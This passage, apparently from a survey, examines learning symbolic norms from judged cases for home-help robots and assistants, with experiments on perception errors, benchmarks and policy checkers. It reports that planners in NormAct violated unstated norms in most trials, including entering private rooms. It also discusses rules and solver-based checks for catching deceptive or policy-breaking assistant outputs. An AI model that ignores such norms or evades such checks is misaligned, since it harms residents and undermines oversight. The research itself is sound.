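With the same method, the learner could have learned the privacy norm despite a missed detection. Suppose the residents report ten intrusions. In nine of them the network detects Anna, and its lowest confidence score is 0.90, so each case has a penalty of 91. In the tenth she is under her blanket, and the network reports an empty room with a confidence of 0.55, which gives a penalty of 56. The full norm leaves only the tenth case uncovered and scores 5 + 56 = 61, while the empty hypothesis scores 875. A rule without `occupied(R)` would cover all ten intrusions, but a single acceptable entry into an empty kitchen, with a penalty of 91, would raise its score to 95, so the learner would choose the full norm.

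This helps only during learning, when the correct descriptions can outweigh the faulty ones. If Anna is under the blanket again tonight, the robot has only one description, which is faulty, and it will enter no matter how good the learned rule is.

The card experiments show the same difference. Cunnington and colleagues replaced a growing share of the pictures with cards from decks that the network had never seen. With the milder changes, the learned rules remained accurate until about 90 per cent of the training examples were affected. But the system's accuracy at naming the winner from new pictures fell steadily as the share of unfamiliar cards rose. A single misread digit can likewise spoil a whole Sudoku grid. Two networks in the Sudoku test read 99.3 and 98.6 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. At those rates, they would read a whole grid with 30 printed digits correctly about 80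 and 66 per cent of the time, respectively.

NSL partly addresses this by translating the learned rules into ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language. Suppose the robot is about to enter the bedroom, and its network gives a probability of 0.9 that somebody is inside, 0.2 that somebody invited the robot and 0.05 that there is an emergency. If these are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The robot could then knock and ask instead of relying on a yes-or-no judgment.

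Both the penalties and these probabilities are only as reliable as the network's confidence scores. On one unfamiliar deck, an ordinary network identified only 7 per cent of the cards, yet gave 96 per cent of its answers a confidence of at least 0.95. In the card game, penalties based on its scores worked no better than giving every example the same penalty. A network designed to recognise unfamiliar input gave only 10 per cent of its answers such high confidence, and its scores helped with the hardest deck. Taking the lowest score also overstates the reliability of longer descriptions. If a description has ten readings with a confidence of 0.95 each, its penalty is 96, although the chance that all ten are right is only 60 per cent.

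Learned rules can look reasonable even when most of the input is wrong. In one run where every example had unfamiliar cards, ILASP learned that the highest card always wins and missed the condition about suits. FastLAS learned rules from rotated digits that declare every small Sudoku grid invalid. A resident might well approve a norm that is missing a condition.

Cunnington and colleagues also gave the same network's readings to learners that don't use logic. In the card game, these learners needed 10,400 examples to come close to what the rule learner achieved with 104. They failed on full-size Sudoku grids, but one of them, a collection of decision trees, did about as well as the rule learner after the researchers gave it three ready-made features about digits in the same row, column or block. These features gave it more help than the rule learner had received. Still, much of the rule learner's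 advantage seems to come from its background knowledge about the grid.

Two other tests used photographs. In one, the system learned to predict crop yields from pictures of leaves, but the yields were artificial. In the other, it learned to sort 67 kinds of indoor scene into five groups, such as shops and homes. With ordinary photographs it learned 67 rules, one for each kind of scene, so the rules amount to a lookup table. The researchers stopped FastLAS after ten minutes in this test and kept the best rules it had found by then.

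With this design, people no longer have to describe each case by hand, but somebody must first label images to train the network. For the card game, people still listed the suits and ranks, defined what makes one card higher than another, and wrote the mode declarations, which allowed only 96 candidate rules. They also specified the form of the one predicate that ILASP had to invent.

### Learning what the predicates look like from verdicts alone

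Training the network and learning the rules together removes the need to label each image. Suppose the system sees two handwritten digits and is told only that the answer is 3. If the rule is addition, the digits must be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. One pair isn't enough to determine which, but over thousands of pairs, the correct reading of each shape fits the answers best.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents NSIL, a system that learns rules and trains a neural network together. It proposes a rule, trains the network as though that rule were correct, adjusts the weights of the examples according to the results, and repeats. Trained on 24,000 pairs without labels for individual digits, the network classified 98.9 per cent of single digits correctly. With 5 per cent of the data, it classified 89.1 per cent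 correctly.

NSIL's running time is sensitive to the size of the vocabulary. On a task that combines arithmetic with a rule for even numbers, it took about eight minutes with a small vocabulary. It took about 16 hours when the vocabulary also included further operations, such as subtraction and division, and eight more predicates for adding a fixed number.

NSIL can also get stuck if its first rule is wrong, because it then trains the network to misread the digits in a way that fits the rule. *NeuralFastLAS* (Charalambous, Aspis and Russo, 2023) avoids this by choosing the final rules only after training the network. It lists the possible readings of each example and builds a reduced rule set in the way FastLAS does. It discards a rule if some example contradicts it under every possible reading. Then it trains the network with all the remaining rules at once, while learning a score for each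 rule.

The table gives the share of correct answers on new images and the average training time. The first three tasks combine three handwritten digits. In the last task, the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. MetaABD is an earlier system that can't learn rules with `not`.

| System | a + b + c | a × b + c | a × b × c | Even or plus nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
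| MetaABD | 33%, 245 min | 94%, 32 min | 94%, 53 min | not tested |
| NSIL | 8%, 18 min | 86%, 47 min | 96%, 25 min | 80%, 14 min |
| NeuralFastLAS | 96%, 0.8 min | 96%, 1.7 min | 97%, 7 min | 98%, 0.3 min |

With a larger vocabulary, the two older systems ran out of time on the arithmetic tasks, while NeuralFastLAS was about as accurate as before. The best purely neural method in the comparison scored between 91 and 98 per cent. It did as well as NeuralFastLAS on the last task, so the main benefit of NeuralFastLAS there was a readable rule.

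The way NeuralFastLAS chooses its final rules would be a problem for norms with rare exceptions. It minimises

|E| × |H| + Σ −log P(z)

where |E| is the number of examples and |H| is the length of the hypothesis. The sum runs over the examples, and P(z) is the probability that the network gives to the most likely reading that makes the rules fit.

Suppose the home-help robot has 100 cases, one of which is the fire. Adding `not emergency` to the norm raises the first term by 100. Without that condition, the norm can fit the fire case if the network misread the picture and the bathroom was empty. Assuming this misreading adds only 14 to the score, even if the network gives an empty bathroom a probability of one in a million. The rule without the exception therefore scores better, and it requires the robot to stay outside during a fire. The rule with the exception would score better only if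 the network gave every such alternative reading a probability below about 4 × 10^−44. This preference for short rules does little harm in digit arithmetic because there are no rare exceptions.

A predicate's name may also stop matching what the network has learned. If the residents usually close the door when they are in a room, a network trained only on verdicts could learn to output `occupied(R)` when the door is closed. The rule would look right to a reader and fit most cases. Cunnington and colleagues noticed a similar shortcut in a puzzle about sets of images, where the system could get some answers right despite misreading the images, as long as it read one of them as a particular digit.

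A system can also consider only a limited number of readings. Two digits have 100 possible readings, four playing cards have about 6.5 million, and thirty yes-or-no predicates have more than a billion. In a later comparison on the card game, two systems of this kind reached a 24-hour time limit with only four players, even though the researchers had given them the rules.

Like the first design, this one removes only the work of describing cases. It needs no labelled images, but people still supply the possible values of each reading, the background knowledge and the language bias. Stein and Naik (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that training neural and symbolic parts together has restricted the field to simplistic problems. They recommend prompting large pretrained models instead. The digit experiments support at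 least the first claim.

### Asking a pretrained model about each picture

A pretrained vision model can already recognise cards, leaves and beds, so it needs far fewer labelled images. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes NeSyGPT, a system that uses BLIP, which answers questions about pictures. NeSyGPT gives BLIP a fixed list of questions, such as which suit a card has, then turns the answers into facts and passes them to ILASP or FastLAS.

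After further training on one picture of each of the 52 cards, BLIP identified 98 per cent of the cards in a standard deck. ILASP then needed only ten judged rounds to learn the rules of the card game, even with ten players. On real photographs of plant leaves, BLIP was right 88 per cent of the time with 380 labelled pictures and 99 per cent with 3,800. The 380 pictures were enough for ILASP to learn the correct rules from 100 examples, although the task was an artificial puzzle about which diseases to eradicate first.

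The researchers also tested versions without a rule learner. In one, BLIP read the pictures and GPT-4 wrote the rules as a program. This worked for adding digits but failed on the less familiar task with even numbers. It did well in the card game with four players but failed with ten, and its results on the plant puzzle were erratic. In another, BLIP received all the pictures at once and gave the final answer directly. This also failed with ten players but did about as well as the full system on the plant puzzle. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models now exist, so its failures are weak evidence against using a current language model alone.

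Computer-generated scenes provide a check on the error arithmetic. Each scene has up to ten objects, each with a size, material, colour and shape. After training on 9,000 images, BLIP described every object correctly in only 41 per cent of the scenes. If every scene had ten objects and the mistakes were independent, this would correspond to about 98 per cent accuracy for each of the 40 properties. NeSyGPT still classified 86 per cent of the scenes correctly, because many mistakes concerned objects that didn't matter to the classification. With 70,000 training images, BLIP described 93 per cent of the scenes perfectly and NeSyGPT classified 98.5 per cent correctly.

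In the version with fewer images, the learned rules averaged 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent for the whole system. The rules may have adapted to BLIP's typical mistakes. If so, installing a better camera or model could make a robot's judgments worse until it relearned its rules.

NeSyGPT also introduces a new kind of error. When BLIP gives an answer that isn't on the permitted list, the system substitutes the permitted answer with the most similar spelling. If the permitted answers are "occupied" and "empty" and BLIP answers "unoccupied", the system picks "occupied", which means the opposite. A designer who anticipates this particular mistake can prevent it.

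People still chose the predicates and wrote the background knowledge and language bias. When GPT-4 also wrote the questions and possible answers, the result was less accurate than the handmade version. GPT-4 did better at writing the code that turns answers into examples, after people fixed small syntax errors.

### Letting a language model choose the vocabulary

The system in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) replaces more manual work than any other discussed here. A language model reads a small sample of descriptions in ordinary English and proposes predicates, their types and the mode declarations. A second instance of the model looks for missing, redundant or irrelevant predicates, while a program checks the syntax. The proposing and checking can continue for up to five rounds. The language model then translates every description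 into facts, and MaxSynth, an ILP system that tolerates some mistakes in the examples, learns the rules.

Fixing the list of predicates in advance keeps a model from using different names for the same condition, which is a common problem. If it describes one evening with `asleep(anna)` and the next with `sleeping(anna)`, a rule learner treats these as unrelated predicates. A fixed list doesn't stop the model from inventing facts, however. If a resident writes that the robot came in while Anna was reading, the model might add `invited(bedroom)` because Anna didn't seem to mind. This fact is false but syntactically correct, so a syntax check won't catch it, and a rule learner would treat the violation as a permitted entry.

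Yang and colleagues tested the system on two artificial tasks. In the first, it had to use the colour, material, style, price and comfort of shoes to learn which ones are suitable for business. The second, Zendo, is a puzzle about coloured pieces that may touch each other. A program used sentence templates to generate 100 descriptions for each dataset, and the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the training labels.

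They compared the system with two methods that use the same language models but no rule learner. One has the model write and revise rules, which can be code, and the other has it write rules in plain English. The table shows the range of accuracy across language models.

| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes rules as code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| Language model writes rules in English | 52–83% | 47–73% |
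| Language model supplies vocabulary and facts, MaxSynth learns rules | 88% | 77–81% |

The first method failed completely with one of the four language models, so its ranges cover only three. With those three, it clearly outperformed the rule learner on shoes, where each description concerns one object with a few properties. The rule learner did better on Zendo, which requires relations between objects. Norms such as the one about guardians are more like Zendo, since they also involve relations. But each test set had only about 20 descriptions, repeated for three datasets, so differences of a few points mean little. The language models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

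Finding a vocabulary was easy in these tasks because a typical template lists a shoe's colour, style, material, price and comfort, and the model only had to turn these into predicates. Yu and colleagues, whose system ADVENT invents predicates for disguised poker hands, also criticise the method for capturing what a text states openly but not patterns that appear only when one compares examples. A resident's complaint that the robot "barged in again" states hardly any of the conditions that matter.

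The study's experiments show two recurring mistakes in the predicates that language models invent. Some predicates break the rules of the logic language, and others fit the few examples provided too closely and don't generalise. Checks in Prolog expose many of these mistakes, but self-criticism can make results worse, and it lowered one model's success rate from 62 to 49 per cent. A growing vocabulary can also reduce success on some tasks. With access to predicates from earlier tasks, success on hands with a single suit fell from 100 to 91 per cent, even though the average over all nine types rose. The study didn't test a language model writing the final rule without an ILP system, so it can't show how much the ILP system contributed.

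### Draft rules and the model's own opinions

Language models can also draft the rules themselves, as in *ALBI*, where people still supply the facts, background knowledge and mode declarations. The models solved most tasks at the first attempt, before receiving any feedback, so on these benchmarks the logic program that tests the drafts mainly confirmed answers the language model could have produced alone.

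A model may have memorized the answer or inferred it from predicate names such as `parent`. To test for this, the researchers replaced every predicate name with a meaningless one such as `p1`. All three models still solved every task, but they averaged 1.9 to 2.6 attempts instead of 1.4 to 1.7.

This control may be weaker than it looks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names of suits and ranks with generic ones, their language model still recognised poker immediately. Only the railway disguise hid the game. A model might also recognise a well-known benchmark by its structure.

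Prior knowledge can help or harm the learning of norms. One task in *ALBI* is to learn a standard method for analysing computer programs without any negative examples. Popper returned a rule that fitted the data by coincidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the textbook solution. GPT-5.4 Pro found a correct rule, then simplified it into a wrong one that still passed the test. A model's knowledge of ordinary manners could similarly make up for missing cases if the residents want what most people want. But suppose they don't mind the robot entering the bedroom and do mind it entering the study, where one of them keeps confidential papers. A model might then draft the conventional norm about bedrooms, and with few judgments about the study, no test would reveal the mistake.

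Renaming the predicates could help here too. If the model drafts a different norm after `bedroom` and `study` are renamed `room1` and `room2`, the names probably influenced the first draft. The residents could then judge a case for which the two drafts give different results.

### From describing cases to checking them

The designs differ in how much of the preparation they take over from people:

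| System | Vocabulary | Facts of each case | Background definitions | Language bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL and FFNSL | People | Network trained on labelled images | People | People |
| NSIL and NeuralFastLAS | People | Network trained on final answers | People | People |
| NeSyGPT | People | Pretrained vision model | People | People |
| Yang and colleagues | Language model | Language model | None used | Language model |
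| ADVENT | Three predicates from people, the rest from a language model | Existing dataset | Language model, for new predicates | Language model, for new predicates |
| *ALBI* | People | People | People | People |

Only one of these systems automated the vocabulary, the facts and the language bias together, and it did so on generated sentences that already listed the relevant properties. *ALBI* automates none of the four jobs completely.

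When the facts are generated automatically, someone also has to check how often they are right. For common predicates this is manageable. In 200 labelled situations, a predicate with 95 per cent accuracy should be wrong about ten times and one with 99 per cent accuracy about twice. Labelling 200 situations for each of 30 predicates takes 6,000 labels, or a little over eight hours at five seconds each.

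Rare predicates are much harder to check. If an emergency occurs at one moment in a thousand, a network that never reports one is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A test on two hundred ordinary situations would probably include no emergency, so it couldn't reveal that the network misses them and that the robot's most important exception therefore never applies. Testers would have to stage emergencies or collect recordings of real ones, and do so again whenever they replaced the model.

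## Whether symbolic norm learning can reach open-world robots and assistants

Testers can stage only the emergencies that somebody has thought of, and a robot in a real home will sooner or later meet others. This is the starting point of the main argument against governing robots and assistants with learned rules:

1. An agent in an open world meets situations whose relevant features nobody can list in advance.
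2. A rule learner can use only the features on its list.
3. A longer list makes learning or reasoning too costly.
4. Systems that fill in the list automatically make too many mistakes, or else they make the moral judgment themselves.

So learned rules cannot govern such an agent.

The conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that symbolic induction, the learning of logical rules from cases, cannot scale at all, which depends mostly on the claim about the resources it needs. It could mean that induction cannot reach the open world alone. The first two premises are enough to support this, because they imply that something other than the learner has to supply the missing features. Or it could mean that other methods make induction unnecessary. This doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because the other methods might fail in the same situations.

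### Features that nobody listed

Supporters and critics of rule learning agree that nobody can foresee every situation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) says that pre-programmed moral rules cannot anticipate every ethical consideration, so an AI system has to reason about each situation as it arises. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls logic-based AI "astonishingly brittle" when faced with the variety of the real world. Dyoub and colleagues also accept that not every situation can be foreseen, but conclude that machines should learn the missing rules from cases.

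That reply works for new combinations of known features. For example, the home-help robot's norm covers a fire in the kitchen at night, although the only fire in its five cases was in the bathroom. The reply doesn't work for a feature that has no predicate.

People can't list every relevant feature in advance, but they recognise most of them on sight. A rule learner can use only the features already on its list, though more can be added. The ethicist working with GenEth added features whenever two cases conflicted, and a language model could propose them much faster.

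Growing the list has a drawback missing from the argument, which is that cases recorded earlier don't contain the new predicate. Suppose a robot has entered the bedroom by invitation 100 times, and 20 of those entries were violations because somebody was undressed. If the designer then adds `undressed_in(R)`, the learner treats it as false in all 100 cases and still can't distinguish the violations from the permitted entries. A vision model could fill in the missing facts if the robot had kept its recordings, but the robot would then have to store video of undressed residents. Without recordings, the residents have to judge new cases.

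A cautious default reduces the need for a complete list. The designer can let the robot do only what a learned permission covers and have it ask about everything else. If 2 per cent of its 1,000 checks a day fell outside those permissions, it would ask 20 questions a day, which might be tolerable at first. But the robot asks only when its description of a situation is unfamiliar. In the original vocabulary, a room with an undressed resident has the same description as any other occupied room, so the robot would go in without asking once it was invited.

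### The cost of a longer list

ILASP supports the premise that computation limits symbolic norm learning, because it has to list every candidate rule. FastLAS is the best evidence against that premise, because it learned from a space of trillions of rules in a few minutes.

The number of possible rules is also more manageable if norms stay short. With 30 features that each describe a single thing, there are 472,761 possible rule bodies of up to four conditions. With 300 features, there are about 5.3 billion. But a single norm probably involves only a few of the 300, so a language model could first pick out 30 that might be relevant, leaving the learner with 472,761 bodies to search. If the model left out a feature the norm depends on, the learner would find no solution or return a poor rule.

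Symbolic induction therefore seems able to scale computationally, at least to some extent. The experiments described so far have not tested whether a learner can find dozens of norms that depend on each other.

### Whether models notice what matters

A front-end may fail to detect a person under a blanket, or it may detect everything but fail to identify what matters. Recent tests suggest the second failure is now more common.

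*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, so keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason on 53.7 per cent of the questions, while people did so on 92.4 per cent. On a verified subset of 200 questions, the paper reports a best score of 58 per cent. Over 70 per cent of the models' errors came from reasoning about norms and fewer than 25 per cent from perception.

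Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the answer key is open to dispute. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers often disagreed with EgoNormia's labels. For a video of someone still mowing a lawn, the next step marked correct was to rake up the clippings. In NoRA, models instead propose their own actions and connect each one to visible facts and reasons. Most of the twelve models scored better on facts than on finding the range of reasonable actions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.42 on facts and 0.37 on actions, out of 1. A low action score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's proposals were unreasonable, since three people who proposed actions for 30 of the clips averaged only 0.26 for agreement with the reference actions.

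One result in NoRA also favours explicit structure. On average, models made better final choices of action when the prompt asked for facts first, then reasons, then actions than they did after free-form deliberation. The structured prompt follows much the same order as applying a rule.

A system given a written case does not have to perceive the scene, but it still has to notice which details are relevant. *Discerning What Matters* tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on standard moral vignettes, which contain little besides the relevant facts, and found that they did at least as well as non-expert humans. On cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

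A later study with some of the same researchers, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), found more stable performance in eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs to 1,000 short cases and compared the features each model listed with and without this noise. The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, versus 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases.

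However, an average can hide the most important omission. Suppose a model names ten features of a case but misses one once noise is added. The other nine might still match at 0.86 while the missing one scores 0.61, about as low as in unrelated cases. The average is then 0.835, which looks like a success even if the missing feature was the fire. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic answer every time.

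Acting on a norm is harder than recognising one. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked directly about norms were about 95 per cent accurate on text and 84 per cent on images. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead tests planners without mentioning the norm, in 550 simulated scenes where they can reach an ordinary goal either acceptably or not, for instance by using a crosswalk or walking straight across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. In the scenes about private rooms, which are closest to the home-help robot's norm, they followed it in 0.7 per cent. Stating the rule raised that figure to 71.3 per cent.

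With Gemini 3 Pro, Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of help:

| What the planner also received | Norm followed | Goal reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 77.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% | 83.6% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.5% | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small vision model trained for this | 50.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
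| A person's description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 74.9% | 59.6% |

The retrieved norms barely helped, perhaps because many had little to do with the scene, though nobody checked their relevance separately. A description of the relevant facts helped almost as much as the rule itself. Gemini had evidently already learned most of these norms but failed to apply them to the scene.

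This partly supports the fourth premise, because a person had already chosen which facts to describe, and that choice is a large part of the normative work. But a learned norm can also help determine which facts the robot checks. If the norm contains `occupied(R)` and `invited(R)`, the robot has to check both at every door, even if it would not have noticed them by itself. The predicates then serve as a checklist, at least for the features they cover.

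### What a learned rule about deception would add

The other half of the fourth premise concerns front-ends that do the moral work themselves. Suppose a language model can already tell whether an assistant's answer is deceptive. A learner that receives the model's verdicts as facts might return this rule:

```
violation(A) :- deceptive(A).
```

A rule that uses the predicate `deceptive` repeats the model's judgment of what is deceptive, including its mistakes, so it can't improve accuracy. The designer could replace `deceptive` with simpler predicates, such as whether a statement is false and whether the assistant had reason to know that. The rule would then do more of the reasoning, but it would also depend on more of the model's judgments, any of which may be wrong. Asking the model directly whether the statement is deceptive could well be more accurate.

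A model can also use the judged cases without turning them into rules. A few hundred short judgments fit into a current model's prompt, and the model can compare a new situation with them. Rezaei and colleagues did something similar by retrieving related examples from their dataset. This improved performance by 10 per cent on held-out questions and nearly doubled it on videos of robots. Anyone arguing for induction has to explain what a learned rule offers beyond using the cases directly.

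Models may apply norms much better when somebody states them. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested this with ambiguous requests, such as "hand me the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty. The expected mug is the clean one if the person is serving drinks, or a dirty one if they are washing up. GPT-4.1 picked the expected object in 57 per cent of scenes when given only a description, 60 per cent when a formal description was added, and 99.6 per cent when the prompt also listed the norms.

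The jump is less impressive than it looks, because Abrams and colleagues generated the scenes from those same norms, so the list was close to an answer key. People often disagreed with that key. In the original human study, between 31 and 65 per cent of responses, depending on the norm, selected only the expected object. The experiment also doesn't show that logic itself helps, since the norms were written in plain English and the formal description didn't consistently improve results across models. A rule learner could supply such sentences if a person or program translated its rules into English, but a household that already knows its norms could just write them down.

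The case for keeping norms in logic therefore rests on inspection, consistency and guarantees. Suppose Anna's family is planning a surprise party and has told the assistant that it may mislead her about that. From their judgments a learner produces:

```
violation(A) :- deceptive(A), not about_surprise(A).
```

The family can read this and notice that it would also let the assistant hide the surprise sale of Anna's car. They could instead ask a language model to explain its verdicts, but explaining one verdict doesn't show how it would decide the next case. Dyoub and colleagues add that simpler models built afterwards to explain a black box often fail to match it.

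People can misunderstand even readable rules. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to access-control policies. On the hardest sub-task, only 39 per cent of answers were right. The figure rose to 93 per cent when people had a tool that computes and summarises the requests a policy allows. A family reviewing thirty interacting norms would probably need similar help.

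A fixed set of rules gives the same verdict whenever the facts are the same, whereas a language model may change its answer when somebody rewords the question. But if the model also decides whether `deceptive` applies, rewording may change that fact and therefore the rules' verdict.

Guarantees also depend on the facts. A solver can prove that no combination of listed facts permits a certain action. *LeanGuard* (2026), which checks an agent's actions against a policy that people have reviewed, offers guarantees of this sort, but they hold only relative to the formal policy and trusted inputs. Logic therefore adds most when machines record the facts, as with the exact amount and account number in a money transfer. It adds least when a predicate such as `deceptive` already contains the moral judgment, because the proof is then only as reliable as the model's opinion of the answer.

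Another benefit, whoever wrote the rule, is that a separate program could check each plan against it before the robot carries the plan out. Across the three NormAct planners, 36 per cent of trials still violated the norm when the planner was given the exact rule. If the checker caught 95 per cent of those violations, fewer than 2 per cent of trials would end in one. That estimate is optimistic, because the planner and the checker might share a camera and miss the same person. Some norms require an action, such as washing a used dish, so the checker would also have to detect when a plan leaves that action out. After a rejection, the planner still has to find an acceptable way to finish the task.

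### Models trained on judgments and documents

Jiang and colleagues took the opposite approach to rule learning with Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers to return a verdict on a sentence. Without being given predicates for bears, children or reasons for killing, it classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

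Delphi matched the crowd workers' judgments on 92.8 per cent of held-out examples. GPT-4, now an old model, matched 79.5 per cent without examples in its prompt. When trained on only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, Delphi still matched 86.9 per cent. That smaller training set contained about 1,700 judgments, far more than the six observations behind the care robot's insulin rule, but it covered everyday life in general.

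The verdicts come from a group of mostly educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues report pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. They conclude that a model trained on judgments also needs top-down constraints, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Kilov and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, object more fundamentally that predicting popular verdicts differs from moral reasoning. They cite a study in which researchers reversed models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

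Delphi also needs a written description of the situation. "Entering a bedroom" and "entering a bedroom where somebody is undressed" would presumably get different verdicts, so a robot that uses Delphi has to detect that somebody is undressed, which is the fact the rule learner's vocabulary lacked. Delphi's advantage over the rule learner is that it doesn't need a predicate for that fact in advance.

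Companies that build assistants rely more on documents written in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies use them in training. The Model Spec separates rules that nobody may override from defaults that developers or users can change, so it has exceptions much like those in a logic program. A model can apply such a text to situations its writers never imagined, and nobody has to define terms such as "harmful" as predicates, but no solver can check whether the model follows the text.

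NormAct gives some idea of how well training of this kind generalizes. Two of its three planners come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three together followed unstated norms in only a quarter of trials. However, the companies wrote their documents mainly for conversation and computer work, whereas the planners had to steer a simulated body from camera images. The result is evidence against the claim that current models make every other source of norms unnecessary, but it doesn't show that rule learners would do better, because NormAct didn't test any.

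### Checking an assistant against a written policy

Logical norms already reach assistants by another route, in which they come from documents instead of judged cases. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that works roughly like this:

1. A customer uploads a document, for instance a company's rules on leave or a bank's policy on mortgages.
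2. The service translates the document into logical rules and variables. Customers can compare each rule with the passage it came from, a feature described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).
3. When the assistant gives an answer, several language models independently translate it into logic. Their level of agreement sets a confidence score, according to the course page DevPath's *automated reasoning checks*.
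4. A solver tests whether the translated answer fits the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the assistant can use the resulting feedback to correct its answer.

Suppose a bank requires a deposit of at least 10 per cent, and its assistant tells a customer with £15,000 that they qualify for a house costing £200,000. The solver finds a contradiction, because the deposit is only 7.5 per cent. But if the models misread the deposit as £50,000, the solver correctly finds no contradiction in the statement it was given, and the wrong answer passes.

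AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99 per cent accuracy "at detecting correct responses". That figure doesn't show how often a wrong answer gets through, which a bank would most want to know. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the result also depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. One of the new workflows is for customers who have written tests in plain language. Such a test resembles a judged case, so even a policy built from a document seems to need examples afterwards.

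Other systems check an agent's actions as well as what it tells people. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model turns an agent's written instructions and list of tools into rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A conventional program rejects rules with syntax errors, contradictions or conditions that can never have any effect. A second language model judges whether the rules mean the same as the original sentences. An external program then enforces the policy while the agent works, so the agent's own reasoning can't override a rule.

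Comparing meanings is the weak point. Vatsa and colleagues found that language models explain access policies fluently but can't reason about them precisely enough for security, even when the model's own explanation serves as the specification. Newer models may do better, but a wrong translation can go unnoticed for a long time if it happens to give the right verdict in every test.

These systems show that symbolic norms can reach assistants. They also reduce the need for induction, since an organisation with a good policy document has little reason to reconstruct it from cases. But many documents are vague, and a translator given "be honest with customers" can produce little more than a rule about `honest`. Households usually have no document. Induction remains useful where people can judge cases more easily than they can write the rule.

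### Norm learning on physical robots

The Andersons' eldercare robot is the clearest physical example among the norm learners discussed so far. It shows that a learned principle can control a real machine, but it doesn't test whether this works in the open world, because the robot reduced every situation to the same ten perceptions. The more recent work using Popper to learn rules for a robot task also avoided the problem of perception, because it gave the learner encoded object positions.

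The tests of general-purpose models cover many more situations but don't involve a physical robot. EgoNormia and NoRA use recorded videos, and NormAct leaves out sensor noise, the control of arms and wheels, and relationships that develop over months. A planner that ignores most unstated norms in clean simulated scenes is unlikely to do better with noisy camera images.

*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) proposes combining the two approaches and illustrates this with a childcare robot called Rosie. Rosie has general norms, but not every specific norm that follows from them. When a child under three asks for a large pair of scissors, Rosie asks a language model whether fetching them would break a norm, then stores the specific norm for future use. Nobody has to specify in advance that the size of the scissors and the age of the child matter.

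This scenario is hypothetical, and it works only if Rosie knows when to ask. A request for scissors is a more obvious occasion to ask than a child quietly chewing on a battery. But if Rosie stores the answer as an explicit norm, the child's parents can read and correct it, for example by allowing blunt scissors when an adult is in the room. A rule learner could treat each correction as a judged case and use it to revise the norm.
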